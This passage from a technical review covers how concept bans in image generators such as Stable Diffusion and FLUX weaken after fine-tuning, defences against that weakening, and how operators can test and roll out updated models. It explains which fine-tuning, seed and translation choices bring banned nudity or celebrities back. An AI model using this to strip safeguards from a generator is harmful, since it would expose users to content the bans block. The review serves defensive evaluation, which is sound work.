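| ESD | 14.4 → 95.0 | 0 → 10.0 | 19.2 → 99.0 | 54.7 → 84.0 |
| SDD | 55.6 → 96.5 | 0 → 10.0 | 0 → 35.5 | – |
| EraseDiff | 0 → 69.3 | 0 → 36.7 | 0.2 → 99.5 | 31.7 → 87.6 |
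| SHS | 7.5 → 89.3 | 0 → 13.3 | 39.9 → 99.9 | 40.3 → 84.8 |
| SalUn | 36.3 → 93.9 | 0 → 10.0 | 83.1 → 91.3 | 84.0 → 87.2 |
| MACE | 4.2 → 39.1 | 10.0 → 26.7 | 4.5 → 3.3 | 27.5 → 31.9 |
| UCE | 0.1 → 0.4 | 0 → 0 | 2.3 → 3.0 | 64.9 → 67.0 |

(SDD has no result for unsafe content because the removal left the model unable to draw anything.)

For ESD, SHS and EraseDiff the objects came back almost completely, and ESD's celebrity ban practically disappeared. Some other rows are less informative, because SalUn had barely removed the objects to begin with and SDD still drew more than half of the celebrities recognisably. The Iron Man figures come from only five prompts, and the margin of error on a result of 10 per cent is 3 to 7 points. Suriyakumar and colleagues write that MACE showed a modest return on all four tasks, but its object score fell slightly.

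The celebrity pictures used for the further training were AI-generated. If they came from the original Stable Diffusion, training on them would move the weights back towards that model and undo more of the earlier update than training on a customer's photographs would.

Suriyakumar and colleagues also tested ESD, SDD and UCE on three of the tasks using version 2.1, with similar results. With ESD, celebrity recognition rose from 29.1 to 92.9 per cent and the share of unsafe pictures from 15.5 to 78.0 per cent, but Iron Man didn't return. With UCE, celebrity recognition again hardly changed, going from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent.

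### Why UCE seemed stable

The test used prompts for which at least 70 per cent of the original model's pictures were inappropriate. UCE had removed very little of this unsafe content, so little could return, and the small rise from 64.9 to 67.0 per cent is no evidence that its ban lasts.

The celebrity result is more impressive, but it needs checking too, because a model that draws noise can't show a celebrity. In the tests described earlier, UCE left version 1.4 drawing noise after 100 celebrity removals. Such a collapse probably doesn't explain this result. Suriyakumar and colleagues say they concentrated on settings where the model stayed useful, and they found UCE just as stable after only five or ten removals, with recognition never above 0.4 per cent.

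They conjecture that UCE lasts because it maps the celebrity's name straight to something general, such as "a person", and changes only the cross-attention layers. That would work best for concepts that depend on a particular word. Nudity doesn't, and there UCE held up less well. Gao, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Unlearning on Diffusion Models*, used UCE to remove nudity from version 1.4 and then fine-tuned the model on harmless pictures. The share of nude pictures rose from 16.9 to 26.8 per cent within 300 steps. (All their scores are multiples of about 0.7 points, which suggests 142 test pictures, so the increase amounts to roughly 14 pictures.)

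An operator who has removed a list of names with UCE therefore has some reason to expect those names to stay removed after an unrelated update. The evidence gives much less reason to expect this for anything users can describe in many ways.

### A car under the word "airplane"

After MACE had removed cars from the model and the model had been trained further, the prompt "A photo of an airplane" sometimes produced a car. Suriyakumar and colleagues looked for such cases with 2,000 prompts about retained objects. They counted a picture only if the model hadn't made the same mistake before the further training.

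SDD had the highest rate, at 0.77 per cent, or about 15 pictures. MACE reached 0.40 per cent and UCE 0.37, while ESD had almost no cases and EraseDiff, SHS and SalUn had none. Those last three methods had let nearly all the removed objects return under their own names, so the two kinds of return don't seem to occur together. With numbers this small, a few misclassified pictures could change the rates noticeably.

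In rare cases, the model produces banned content that the user didn't ask for, which is awkward for a hosted service. A prompt filter can't help because the prompt is harmless, so only a check on the finished picture would catch it.

### How little training it takes

Suriyakumar and colleagues varied the amount of further training after MACE had removed ten celebrities, and found that training with more pictures or for more steps brought the celebrities back more often. The recogniser identified removed celebrities 12 per cent of the time after just 20 steps with 250 pictures, and 16 per cent of the time after 1,000 steps with only 50 pictures.

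They also varied how many concepts they removed at once. With ESD, removing more concepts made them return much more strongly. With the other six methods, the number made no clear difference.

Twenty steps seems too few to learn a face from scratch, especially from pictures of other people. The face was more likely still in the weights. That would fit the abrupt threshold that Lee and colleagues found. Just past that threshold, a small shift in the weights could undo a removal. *An Illusion of Unlearning* (2026) offers a related explanation for networks with a final classifier. In these networks, many removal methods appear to succeed mainly because the classifier no longer matches the features it receives. If image generators behave similarly, later training only has to repair a connection to bring the face back.

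### The overlap argument

To explain why unrelated pictures can have this effect, Suriyakumar and colleagues analyse a much simpler model. It has no prompt, and it estimates the noise in a picture $x_t$ by multiplying the picture by a single matrix $W$. The removed concept is a set of directions, $C$, and $P_C$ is the projection that keeps only the part of a vector lying in $C$. They assume that the removal was perfect, so that $P_CW=0$. The gradients from the new pictures span another set of directions, $S$. Their main result is

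$$\lVert P_C\nabla_WL_t\rVert_F\ \ge\ 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

The left side measures how strongly the new training pushes $W$ back into the forgotten directions. Here $1-\alpha_t$ is the share of noise in the input, and $\gamma$ measures the overlap between $S$ and $C$.

If the forgotten direction is (1, 0, 0) and the new gradients all lie along (0.6, 0.8, 0), then $\gamma$ is $0.6^2=0.36$. With a noise share of 0.25, the push is at least $2\times0.5\times0.6=0.6$. If the gradients lay along (0, 1, 0), the bound would be zero because the directions would not overlap. In a network with millions of weights, two sets of directions are unlikely to be exactly perpendicular, and Suriyakumar and colleagues conclude that some return is inevitable.

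A second bound concerns how far the weights move. Where the new pictures vary little, the loss is nearly flat, and the weights have to move a long way to reach its lowest point. A gradient of 0.1 moves them by 0.05 if the curvature is 2, but by 1 if the curvature is 0.1. A small gradient can therefore cause a large change in the weights if training continues for long enough.

The proof does not fully support the conclusion, because $\gamma$ is the smallest overlap of any direction in $S$ and a single perpendicular direction makes it zero. If the new gradients in the example also included (0, 0, 1), the guaranteed push would drop from 0.6 to 0, even though the first direction would overlap as much as before.

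The analysis also doesn't establish that overlap governs the return, though the idea is plausible. When $P_CW=0$, the gradient in the forgotten directions is exactly $-2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,P_C$, which doesn't depend on the new pictures. This simple model has to estimate noise in every direction, so any training pushes it back into $C$, with or without overlap. Unlike this model, a real generator is nonlinear, and its bans depend on prompts.

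### The old behaviour returns first

Better evidence for the overlap idea comes from experiments that vary how closely the new training pictures resemble the banned content. In *Safety Alignment Backfires*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and then trained the model on one of three sets of cartoon pictures. The Pokémon set contains no people, the Naruto set comes from a Japanese cartoon series, and the Danbooru set consists of drawings that are sometimes suggestive. The researchers reviewed the pictures themselves, and none was supposed to show exposed body parts.

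After nudity was removed with ESD, trained as a LoRA adapter, exposed body parts appeared in 4.5 per cent of the test pictures. The figure rose to 12.0 per cent after training on Pokémon, 14.0 on Naruto and 25.3 on Danbooru. Similarity to the banned content seems to matter, though even the Pokémon pictures, which contain no people, nearly tripled the rate. Training the original model on the same three sets lowered its rate from 56.5 per cent to an average of 50.8, so the increases didn't come from learning nudity from the cartoons.

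Not every combination failed. When Kim and colleagues trained the ban into all the weights and then learned the Pokémon style with LoRA, a classifier flagged 8.9 per cent of pictures, compared with 9.2 per cent before that second step.

In the runs where the ban failed, nudity came back before the model had learned the cartoon style. A developer who stops early to protect the ban could therefore end up with neither the ban nor the style. With a handful of pictures, unsafe output rose quickly and then levelled off, but with up to 848 pictures it kept growing and reached about 70 per cent in some runs after SDD.

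Kim and colleagues next subtracted the new adapter from the original weights to see what it had learned. Sample pictures then showed less nudity, even for explicit prompts, so the adapter seems to have learned the reverse of the safety adapter along with the cartoon style. Another test, with five photographs of sneakers, supports this. They trained one sneaker adapter with the safety adapter in place and another without it, then loaded each into the original model. With the first, 62 per cent of pictures were harmful, compared with 32 per cent with the second.

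They saw something similar in FLUX.1-dev. Before fine-tuning, 3 per cent of its pictures contained an artist's signature when the prompt asked for one. After 2,000 steps on Pokémon pictures, which have no signatures, 25 per cent did. But FLUX.1's developer hasn't published how it aligned the model, so it isn't certain that anyone had deliberately suppressed signatures.

### Taking the safeguard off during training

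If the new adapter learns to cancel the safety adapter, the obvious remedy is to remove the safety adapter while the new one trains. Kim and colleagues call this Modular LoRA. The final weights are

$$W^\star=W_0+\Delta W_{\text{safe}}+\Delta W_{\text{ft}}^\star$$

where $W_0$ are the original weights, $\Delta W_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety adapter and $\Delta W_{\text{ft}}^\star$ is the new adapter, trained on $W_0$ alone.

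Suppose the safety adapter lowers a weight from 1.0 to 0.6, and the original value also suits the cartoon pictures. Ordinary fine-tuning starts at 0.6 and might raise the weight to 0.9, which undoes most of the ban. If the safety adapter is removed first, training starts at 1.0 and changes the weight little, perhaps to 1.02. Adding the adapter back then lowers the weight by 0.4, to 0.62.

The table shows the percentage of pictures with exposed body parts, averaged over the three cartoon sets in the last column.

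| Removal method and later training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ESD, all weights | 11.5 | 27.4 |
| ESD, LoRA with safety adapter attached | 4.5 | 17.1 |
| ESD, LoRA trained separately | 4.5 | 6.1 |
| SDD, all weights | 4.3 | 24.8 |
| SDD, LoRA with safety adapter attached | 3.7 | 29.1 |
| SDD, LoRA trained separately | 3.7 | 1.8 |

The separate adapters keep the ban close to its original strength. The slight improvement for SDD may be due to chance. The detector sometimes mistakes balls and fruit for body parts, and Kim and colleagues warn against reading much into small differences.

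Separate training also reduced nudity in pictures made from harmless prompts. After ordinary LoRA training on Danbooru, the SDD model showed exposed body parts in 19 per cent of these pictures, compared with 14 per cent for the original model, which had no ban. With separate training, the figure was 1 per cent.

For a broader ban on harmful pictures, the share of inappropriate pictures rose from 41.4 to 66.6 per cent with ordinary LoRA training, but only to 48.7 per cent with separate training. The main weakness here is the ban itself, because about two in five pictures were inappropriate even before the increase.

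The method barely reduces image quality. The FID on ordinary captions was 16.5 for the original model and 18.0 for the model with the ban, whether the ban was an adapter or part of the weights. Models with either kind of ban also learned new subjects about equally well from a few photographs.

Kim and colleagues describe their method as an intermediate solution. They combined one safety adapter with one new adapter at a time, but an operator with dozens of each would face the merging problems described earlier. The method also depends on the person doing the fine-tuning, who needs to have the original weights and remember to put the safeguard back.

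### Preparing the weights for later training

A developer who publishes a model can't rely on that, because most people who fine-tune it will just load the weights and start training. The developer can instead train the ban so that later training weakens it less.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Resilient Safety-driven Unlearning for Diffusion Models against Downstream Fine-tuning*, do this by simulating the later training during the removal. Their method, ResAlign, minimises

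$$L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)+a\,R(\theta)+b\,\big[L_{\text{harm}}(\theta_{\text{FT}})-L_{\text{harm}}(\theta)\big]$$

$L_{\text{harm}}$ is low when the model is bad at drawing harmful pictures, and $R$ keeps the model's noise estimates for harmless prompts close to those of the original model. $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ denotes the weights after a simulated round of fine-tuning, so the bracket measures how much harm that round would bring back. The constants $a$ and $b$ set the balance.

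The hard part is working out how a change in $\theta$ now will affect harm after fine-tuning. An exact answer would mean storing and differentiating every simulated step. Li and colleagues instead treat the fine-tuned weights as the solution of a simpler problem:

$$\theta_{\text{FT}}=\arg\min_{\theta'}\ L_{\text{FT}}(\theta')+\tfrac12\lVert\theta'-\theta\rVert^2$$

Fine-tuning lowers the loss on the new pictures while keeping the weights near their starting values. The program then needs only the slope of the harm loss and the curvature of the fine-tuning loss at the end point. For a model with a single weight, a slope of $g$ and a curvature of $h$, the answer is $g/(1+h)$, or about 0.67 when $g=1$ and $h=0.5$.

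With millions of weights the program can't do this division directly, so it starts at zero and repeatedly replaces its estimate $x$ with $g-hx$. In the example this gives 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.625, closing in on 0.67. (If the curvature were above 1, the estimates would swing further apart, so the method relies on a fairly flat loss.)

Nobody knows in advance how users will fine-tune a model, so ResAlign simulates a variety of datasets, training methods and settings. Li and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data could bring models with existing bans close to their original harmfulness. They report that ResAlign consistently kept more of the ban and preserved the quality of ordinary pictures well. An earlier defence, LCFDSD, was designed to separate harmful from harmless pictures inside the model. In Li and colleagues' tests, it noticeably damaged ordinary pictures and improved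 safety only slightly.

The meta-unlearning method of Gao and colleagues simulates something harsher, which is training on the banned pictures themselves. It adds to an existing removal method an objective that is approximately

$$-L(\theta;D_f)+\tau\,\lVert g_f\rVert^2+\tau\zeta\,g_f^\top g_r$$

where $L(\theta;D_f)$ is the ordinary training loss on banned pictures, $g_f$ is its gradient and $g_r$ is the gradient for pictures the model should keep. $\tau$ is the size of a training step, and $\zeta$ is a chosen constant. Minimising the middle term makes the banned concept slow to relearn. The last term makes relearning it harm related concepts. With $g_f=(1,0)$ and $g_r=(-0.5,0.5)$, a step of $-0.1\,g_f$ lowers the loss on banned pictures by about 0.1 and raises the loss on the others by 0.05.

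Gao and colleagues designed this to counter deliberate misuse, but they also fine-tuned their models on harmless pictures. The table shows the percentage of nude pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 before and after 300 steps of this fine-tuning, and the FID on ordinary captions before fine-tuning. The original model's FID was 16.71. RECE repeats UCE's edit on text vectors that still produce the concept.

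| Removal method | Nudity, ordinary version | Nudity, prepared version | FID, ordinary | FID, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD, mild setting | 6.34 → 14.79 | 0 → 4.23 | 16.01 | 16.98 |
| SDD | 1.41 → 18.31 | 0 → 7.75 | 21.12 | 21.78 |
| UCE | 16.90 → 26.76 | 1.41 → 4.23 | 17.59 | 19.20 |
| RECE | 4.93 → 7.75 | 4.23 → 5.63 | 17.47 | 18.19 |

Preparation raised the FID by 0.7 to 1.6 in these four cases and lowered it for two stronger settings of ESD, so any loss of image quality was small. The prepared models produced less nudity before fine-tuning, so part of the gain comes from more thorough removal. But nudity also rose less during fine-tuning, by 2.8 points instead of 9.9 for UCE.

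The damage to related concepts could be a nuisance if the rule changes. An operator who later decides to allow artistic nudity would have to train on the pictures that trigger the damage. When Gao and colleagues trained a prepared model on such pictures, the word "woman" at first produced images with no human features, and their quality stayed fairly low over the 12 steps shown. Anyone who prepares a model this way should also keep the unprepared weights.

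### Reapply, separate or prepare

A company that fine-tunes a model on customers' pictures controls the whole process, so it can use any of the three remedies. Filtering the pictures isn't enough, because harmless ones can weaken a ban too. Keeping the ban in its own adapter looks like the best default, because it needs no extra training and held up well in Kim and colleagues' tests.

If the ban is already in the weights, the company can apply it again after every update. With UCE this takes seconds. Lyu and colleagues measured 0.7 hours per concept for ESD, so reapplying twenty bans for each of a hundred customers a day would take 1,400 processor-hours. Each repetition is also another sequential update, which can damage the concepts the model should keep, including whatever the customer has just taught it. Suriyakumar and colleagues stopped after one removal and one round of fine-tuning,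 so their results don't show whether a ban lasts any longer the second time.

It is hard to say whether a separate adapter or prepared weights protect better, because the experiments used different prompts, detectors and training pictures. In the two sets of experiments, the nudity rate for SDD went from 3.7 to 1.8 per cent with a separate adapter and from 0 to 7.75 per cent with preparation. Testing both methods on the same data would be easy and useful.

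For published weights, preparation is the only one of the three that doesn't depend on what the next user does. But it has to be repeated for each new ban, and some of the removed content still returns. Suriyakumar and colleagues ask who is responsible when somebody fine-tunes a published model in good faith and its safeguards disappear, but they don't answer. Whoever is responsible, the developer could publish a list of the removed concepts and a set of test prompts with the weights, because people who fine-tune the model can't otherwise know what to check.

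## Testing an updated model before and after release

Suppose the operator of a hosted image service has already removed 99 characters and celebrities from its generator and now removes Pikachu. Before releasing the new version, the operator has to check that Pikachu is gone, that the other 99 are still gone, and that the model can still draw everything else. It should decide beforehand what counts as a pass, and run the tests with the service's filters off.

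### Is Pikachu gone?

To test whether an update has removed Pikachu, the operator can prompt for the character and measure the share of pictures in which a detector still finds it. A model that draws only noise would pass this test and get a low CLIP score for "Pikachu", so the operator also has to check that the model still draws the rest of the prompt, such as the skateboard and the lake in "Pikachu on a skateboard beside a lake".

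*Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (Moon, Lee and colleagues, 2024) measured this on Stable Diffusion 1.5. A language model listed the other objects in each prompt, and a vision-language model looked for them in the picture. For prompts about characters, it found 61 per cent of the other objects after Concept Ablation and 57 per cent with the original model. The researchers suggest that the original scored lower because it also had to draw the character.

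The choice of prompts can also hide a failure. When Moon and colleagues translated their prompts about celebrities into five other European languages, Concept Ablation's failure rate rose from 2 to 13 per cent. They also found that the I2P benchmark is a weak test for explicit and violent content, because the original model produced such content for only 34 per cent of the I2P prompts, compared with 65 per cent of the team's own prompts. An operator should therefore run its test prompts on the old model first, because a prompt that never produced the unwanted content can't show that the update removed it.

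Testing a ban on a broad category requires prompts for specific things within it. Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, used six methods to remove categories such as "vehicle" from Stable Diffusion 1.4, then prompted the edited models for particular vehicles, such as cars. A classifier still found a vehicle in 92 to 95 per cent of the pictures, compared with 96 per cent for the unedited model.

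Removing 63 variants of "couch", such as "red couch" and "large couch", one after another suppressed couches better than removing them all at once. But the comparison covered only couches, and 63 successive removals could have damaged the model's ability to generate many other things.

The starting noise also affects test results, and benchmarks often fix it so that others can reproduce them. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, took prompts that had passed with the benchmark's noise and changed only the noise. The removed concept came back in up to 55 per cent of the pictures, depending on the removal method. A test therefore needs several random noise samples for each prompt.

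They attribute the problem to training on random noise that often wouldn't have produced the concept anyway. Their remedy gives each training example a weight

$$w_i=\frac{A_i}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}A_j}$$

where $A_i$ is a classifier's confidence that the picture generated from noise sample $i$ shows the concept. For four samples with confidences of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the weights are 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0. Training then concentrates on the first sample. This cut the return of nudity under new noise by 67 per cent on average over four removal methods. An operator who uses this remedy should test with a different classifier, since the model may have learned to exploit the first one's mistakes.

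### How many pictures are enough?

If a ban fails with probability $p$ and the pictures are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ pictures is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Lee and colleagues used 40 pictures to test each removed style. Even with no failures in 40 pictures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 7.2 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, so the ban could still be failing once in every 14 pictures. To lower the bound to 0.1 per cent, the operator needs about 3,000 pictures with no failures, or about 4,740 with one failure.

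These figures assume a perfect detector. Moon and colleagues' character detector identified about 83 per cent of pictures correctly in a test on Disney characters. If a detector misses 17 per cent of Pikachus, the bound after 40 apparently clean pictures rises to 8.7 per cent. Pictures from the same prompt also tend to succeed or fail together, so one picture from each of 40 prompts is better evidence than five pictures from each of eight.

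If the operator tests the new ban and every earlier one after each of 100 updates, that takes

$$1+2+\dots+100=5{,}050$$

concept tests, or 202,000 pictures at 40 each. At the three seconds per picture that Lyu and colleagues measured on version 1.4, one processor would need about a week. With 3,000 pictures per test, the total is 15 million pictures and 12,600 processor-hours, about a twelfth of the time it took to train the first Stable Diffusion.

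A small test of 40 pictures is enough to find a ban that has collapsed. If a ban fails 10 per cent of the time, the test will show at least one failure 98.5 per cent of the time. But a ban that fails 1 per cent of the time will pass two tests in three. A reasonable compromise is to use 40 pictures for each old ban after every update, and 3,000 for the new ban and for any old one whose failure would do serious harm. If all 100 bans pass the small test, the 4,000 clean pictures put their average failure rate below about 0.075 per cent, though a single ban could be much worse.

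### Bananas and other neighbours

After removing Pikachu from version 1.5 with several methods, Moon and colleagues prompted the models for "a photo of banana". The original model drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten pictures. The count was six after UCE, four after Concept Ablation, two after ESD and one after Receler, which trains small added modules against adversarial prompts. MACE produced some bananas in the wrong colour. Ten pictures are too few to distinguish UCE's result from the original's, but a fall from eight to one is unlikely to be chance.

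An operator who tested only other cartoon characters would have missed this. Moon and colleagues chose their test words automatically, taking the 100 dictionary entries that CLIP rated most similar to the removed concept. These include some for things that share only a colour or a shape with it.

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) compared five methods on more than 100 concepts, using Stable Diffusion 1.4 as the original model. They chose neighbours by type, such as similar-looking animals, artists with similar styles, and pairs like "sun and moon". The table shows how often CLIP recognised the requested concept.

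| Method | Removed object | Its synonyms | Similar objects | Artists similar to a removed one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 68.3% | 82.7% | 61.0% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 50.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 37.7% | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 39.1% | 64.3% | 27.4% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 20.0% | 65.4% | 22.8% |

UCE preserved objects similar to the removed one almost perfectly, but the removed object was still recognisable in four out of ten pictures. Every method worked less well on synonyms, such as "kitten" when "cat" had been removed. Amara and colleagues conclude that models edited in these ways aren't ready for deployment.

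In experiments, adding similar concepts ("neighbours") to the list of concepts protected during training preserved them better, but the removed concept gradually returned as the list grew. An operator who lengthens the list to repair a neighbour therefore has to check again that the unwanted concept is still removed. The operator also has to test neighbours that aren't on the list, because testing only protected ones will make the damage look smaller than it is.

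After an object is removed, a model can still draw neighbouring objects but give them the wrong attributes. Saha and colleagues used prompts that gave an attribute to the removed object but not to a second object, such as a blue couch and a potted plant. The second object took on the attribute in 52 to 61 per cent of pictures after removal, compared with 35 per cent before. A detector that checks only whether the plant is present would miss this error.

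### Can the model still put things together?

Test prompts unrelated to the removed concept should include some that combine several objects. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Erasure or Erosion?*, give the example "a green banana and a brown dog". After the concept of nudity was removed, some models left out one object or mixed up the colours.

The researchers compared 17 versions of removal methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4. They used T2I-CompBench++, which covers eight skills, such as matching colours to objects, counting and placing one thing beside another. They also ran 12 of the methods on GenEval. To measure removal, they used 200 I2P prompts that had led the original model to produce nudity. They also rewrote each prompt without the nudity, for instance changing "a naked man" to "a man", and checked automatically whether the new picture matched.

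| Method | Nudity removed | T2I-CompBench++ | GenEval | Match to rewritten prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0% | 0.321 | 0.459 | 0.273 | 17.9 |
| Lyu and colleagues' adapters | 59.0% | 0.322 | 0.463 | 0.265 | 18.0 |
| MACE | 89.5% | 0.267 | 0.386 | 0.173 | 18.8 |
| ESD | 93.0% | 0.287 | 0.408 | 0.248 | 18.0 |
| UCE | 93.5% | 0.324 | 0.440 | 0.268 | 18.2 |
| ACE | 99.5% | 0.321 | 0.466 | 0.233 | 18.3 |
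| ResAlign, setting that favours utility | 100% | 0.312 | – | 0.242 | 18.5 |
| ADV | 100% | 0.203 | 0.412 | 0.097 | 18.5 |
| SalUn | 100% | 0.166 | 0.137 | 0.070 | 23.0 |
| EraseDiff | 100% | 0.052 | 0.016 | 0.020 | 73.1 |

(ACE applies the removal to the noise estimates both with and without a prompt. ADV is an adversarially trained method.)

The results reported by Komaei Koma and colleagues are more encouraging than their conclusion that effective removal consistently makes models worse at combining things. SalUn and EraseDiff removed nudity along with nearly everything else, but ACE removed almost all of the nudity with no loss in the average score. ResAlign had no failures on 200 prompts, which still allows a failure rate of up to 1.5 per cent, and its average score fell by 3 per cent.

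An average score can hide a decline in a single skill. ACE's score for placing objects left, right, above or below each other fell from 0.117 to 0.080, while its score for textures rose from 0.397 to 0.433. An operator should therefore set a minimum score for each skill it cares about.

Percentage changes also mislead when the original model was bad at the task. On GenEval's position test, the original scored only 0.033, and every reported change is a multiple of one thirteenth. So the original probably got 13 pictures right, and the "7.7 per cent improvement" reported for two of the methods was one more correct picture.

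### Quality and overall rankings

FID, the usual measure of image quality, didn't reflect most of this damage. ADV lost more than a third of its T2I-CompBench++ score, but its FID was 18.5, close to the original's 17.9. FID compares two sets of pictures as a whole and doesn't compare each picture with its prompt, so a sharp photograph of the wrong thing may raise the score very little.

FID on ordinary captions can also miss damage to concepts close to the removed one. Amara and colleagues used a model trained on people's judgements to score visible faults in pictures of animals similar to cats. The score, where higher means fewer faults, fell from 87.7 to between 72 and 75, depending on which of three methods removed "cat". Eleven people from the researchers' institution also compared 50 pairs of pictures of retained concepts, and generally preferred the original model's pictures to those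 made after a UCE edit. A release test should also have people look at pictures of concepts similar to the removed one.

Combining all these measures into one ranking can hide how poorly a method removes a concept. Moon and colleagues ranked seven methods on each of nine measures, and UCE had the best average rank. It came first for image quality and for retaining similar concepts, but sixth for removal. The removed concept still appeared in 25 per cent of UCE's pictures, compared with 9 per cent of Receler's. For a takedown, an operator should first reject every version that fails to enforce the ban, and then compare the quality of the rest.

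Rankings also change with the benchmark. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) compares 13 methods on version 1.4 and finds that interventions such as Safe Latent Diffusion suppress sexual and violent content better than fine-tuning does. In Moon and colleagues' test on version 1.5, however, such content appeared in 34 per cent of pictures with Safe Latent Diffusion and 27 per cent with Receler, which needs training.

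*eval-unlearn* (Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues, 2026) presents a free software library that makes such comparisons easier by testing 12 removal methods on nine measures under common settings. But its public leaderboard covers only nudity, and an operator removing Pikachu would still have to supply its own prompts and neighbouring concepts.

### Combinations of adapters

If the operator stores its updates as adapters, it also has to test them together. *LoRango* (2026) shows that adapters that pass inspection individually may still be unsafe when a user loads them together. The operator should approve combinations as well as individual files.

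The natural approach is to repeat the ban and quality tests with each combination of adapters loaded. Twenty adapters make 190 pairs, so testing a single ban with 40 pictures per pair takes 7,600 pictures. Even if every pair passes, three adapters together may still fail, and there are 1,140 sets of three and more than a million combinations in all. A hosted service can avoid most of this work by offering a short list of tested combinations. If it lets users upload their own adapters, it can't test every combination in advance, so it needs to check each finished picture.

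### From Stable Diffusion to FLUX

In September 2026, Mansi and colleagues still used Stable Diffusion 1.4 as their base and listed version 2 and SDXL as future work. The newer FLUX generators differ from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in ways that matter for removal. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) lists a transformer in place of the older denoising network, a second text encoder (T5), a different way of encoding positions, and a different training objective (flow matching).

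In the simplest form of flow matching, the program mixes a clean latent $z_0$ with noise $\epsilon$ along a straight line. The network learns to predict the velocity $v$, the direction from the picture to the noise:

$$z_t=(1-t)\,z_0+t\,\epsilon,\qquad v=\epsilon-z_0$$

FLUX predicts velocity, which is the noise minus the latent. If one number in the latent is 0.2 and the noise is 1.0, the velocity is 0.8 at every noise level. A formula written for noise estimates therefore needs changing for FLUX. *EraseAnything++* (2026) applies ESD's idea to velocities. It trains a LoRA adapter to push the model's prediction for the unwanted concept towards its prediction for an empty prompt. It also weakens the transformer's attention to the words naming the concept.

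Choosing neighbouring concepts is also harder. According to *EraseAnything++*, T5 isn't precise enough to measure how similar two words are, so selecting related concepts by their text vectors doesn't work. Lee and colleagues' gradient projection depends on such a selection. LACU instead compares predictions inside the generator, so that part of the method may carry over more easily.

*FlowErase-RL* says that removal techniques for Stable Diffusion don't transfer to FLUX. That claim is too strong if it includes the ideas behind them, since developers can adapt ESD's objective. But there is little evidence that the older methods work well on FLUX. In the attention-correction tests described earlier, UCE and ESD hardly changed how often FLUX.1-dev produced nudity for I2P prompts.

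Several newer methods are specific to flow matching. *FlowErase-RL* uses reinforcement learning, with separate rewards for removing a concept and for preserving the rest. *Differential Vector Erasure* (2026) needs no training, because it removes the concept's direction from the velocity while the model generates an image. *FlowErase-OPD* (2026) removes several concepts by training a specialist model for each one, then training a single LoRA adapter to imitate all the specialists.

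That is closer to joint removal than to a long series of updates. There seems to be no published test on FLUX comparable to the series of ten, twelve and 100 removals on Stable Diffusion. An operator using FLUX can expect the same kinds of problem, since its updates also change shared weights, but has no good basis for predicting how many removals will make the model break down. The sample-size arithmetic applies to any generator.

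### Release in stages, and going back

Test prompts never cover everything users will ask for, so a hosted service can release the new version to a few users first. A service that makes a million pictures a day might send 1 per cent of requests to the new version for several days, then 10 per cent, then all of them. Meanwhile, it should compare the new version with the old one on an equal, randomly chosen share of requests, because what people ask for changes from day to day.

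Suppose the image check blocks 50 of 10,000 pictures from the old version on the first day and 70 of 10,000 from the new one. If the two versions were equally safe, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 7 per cent of the time. After four days at the same rates, the counts would be 200 and 280, and chance would produce a gap at least that large less than once in a thousand. The operator can act sooner on a single severe failure, such as a sexual picture of a child.

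A falling block rate doesn't necessarily mean fewer faults, since the image check may miss faults that look different in the new version's pictures. Users also rarely request any particular banned celebrity. The operator should therefore keep running its fixed test prompts after release, and review complaints and wrongly refused requests as well as blocked pictures.

An operator can roll back an update only if it has kept the old weights together with the matching adapters, text encoder, filters and settings. It can then send every request back to the old version within minutes. Because the old version can still draw Pikachu, the operator needs to add a temporary rule to the service blocking the character before it switches. The operator can't recall pictures that users have already saved or posted.

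A developer can't roll back published weights that people have already downloaded, and some people may have merged the faulty weights into their own models. Old weights can stay in use for years. Researchers still use Stable Diffusion 1.4 four years after its release. A developer who plans to publish an update should therefore run it on a hosted service first, while switching back to the previous version is still possible.
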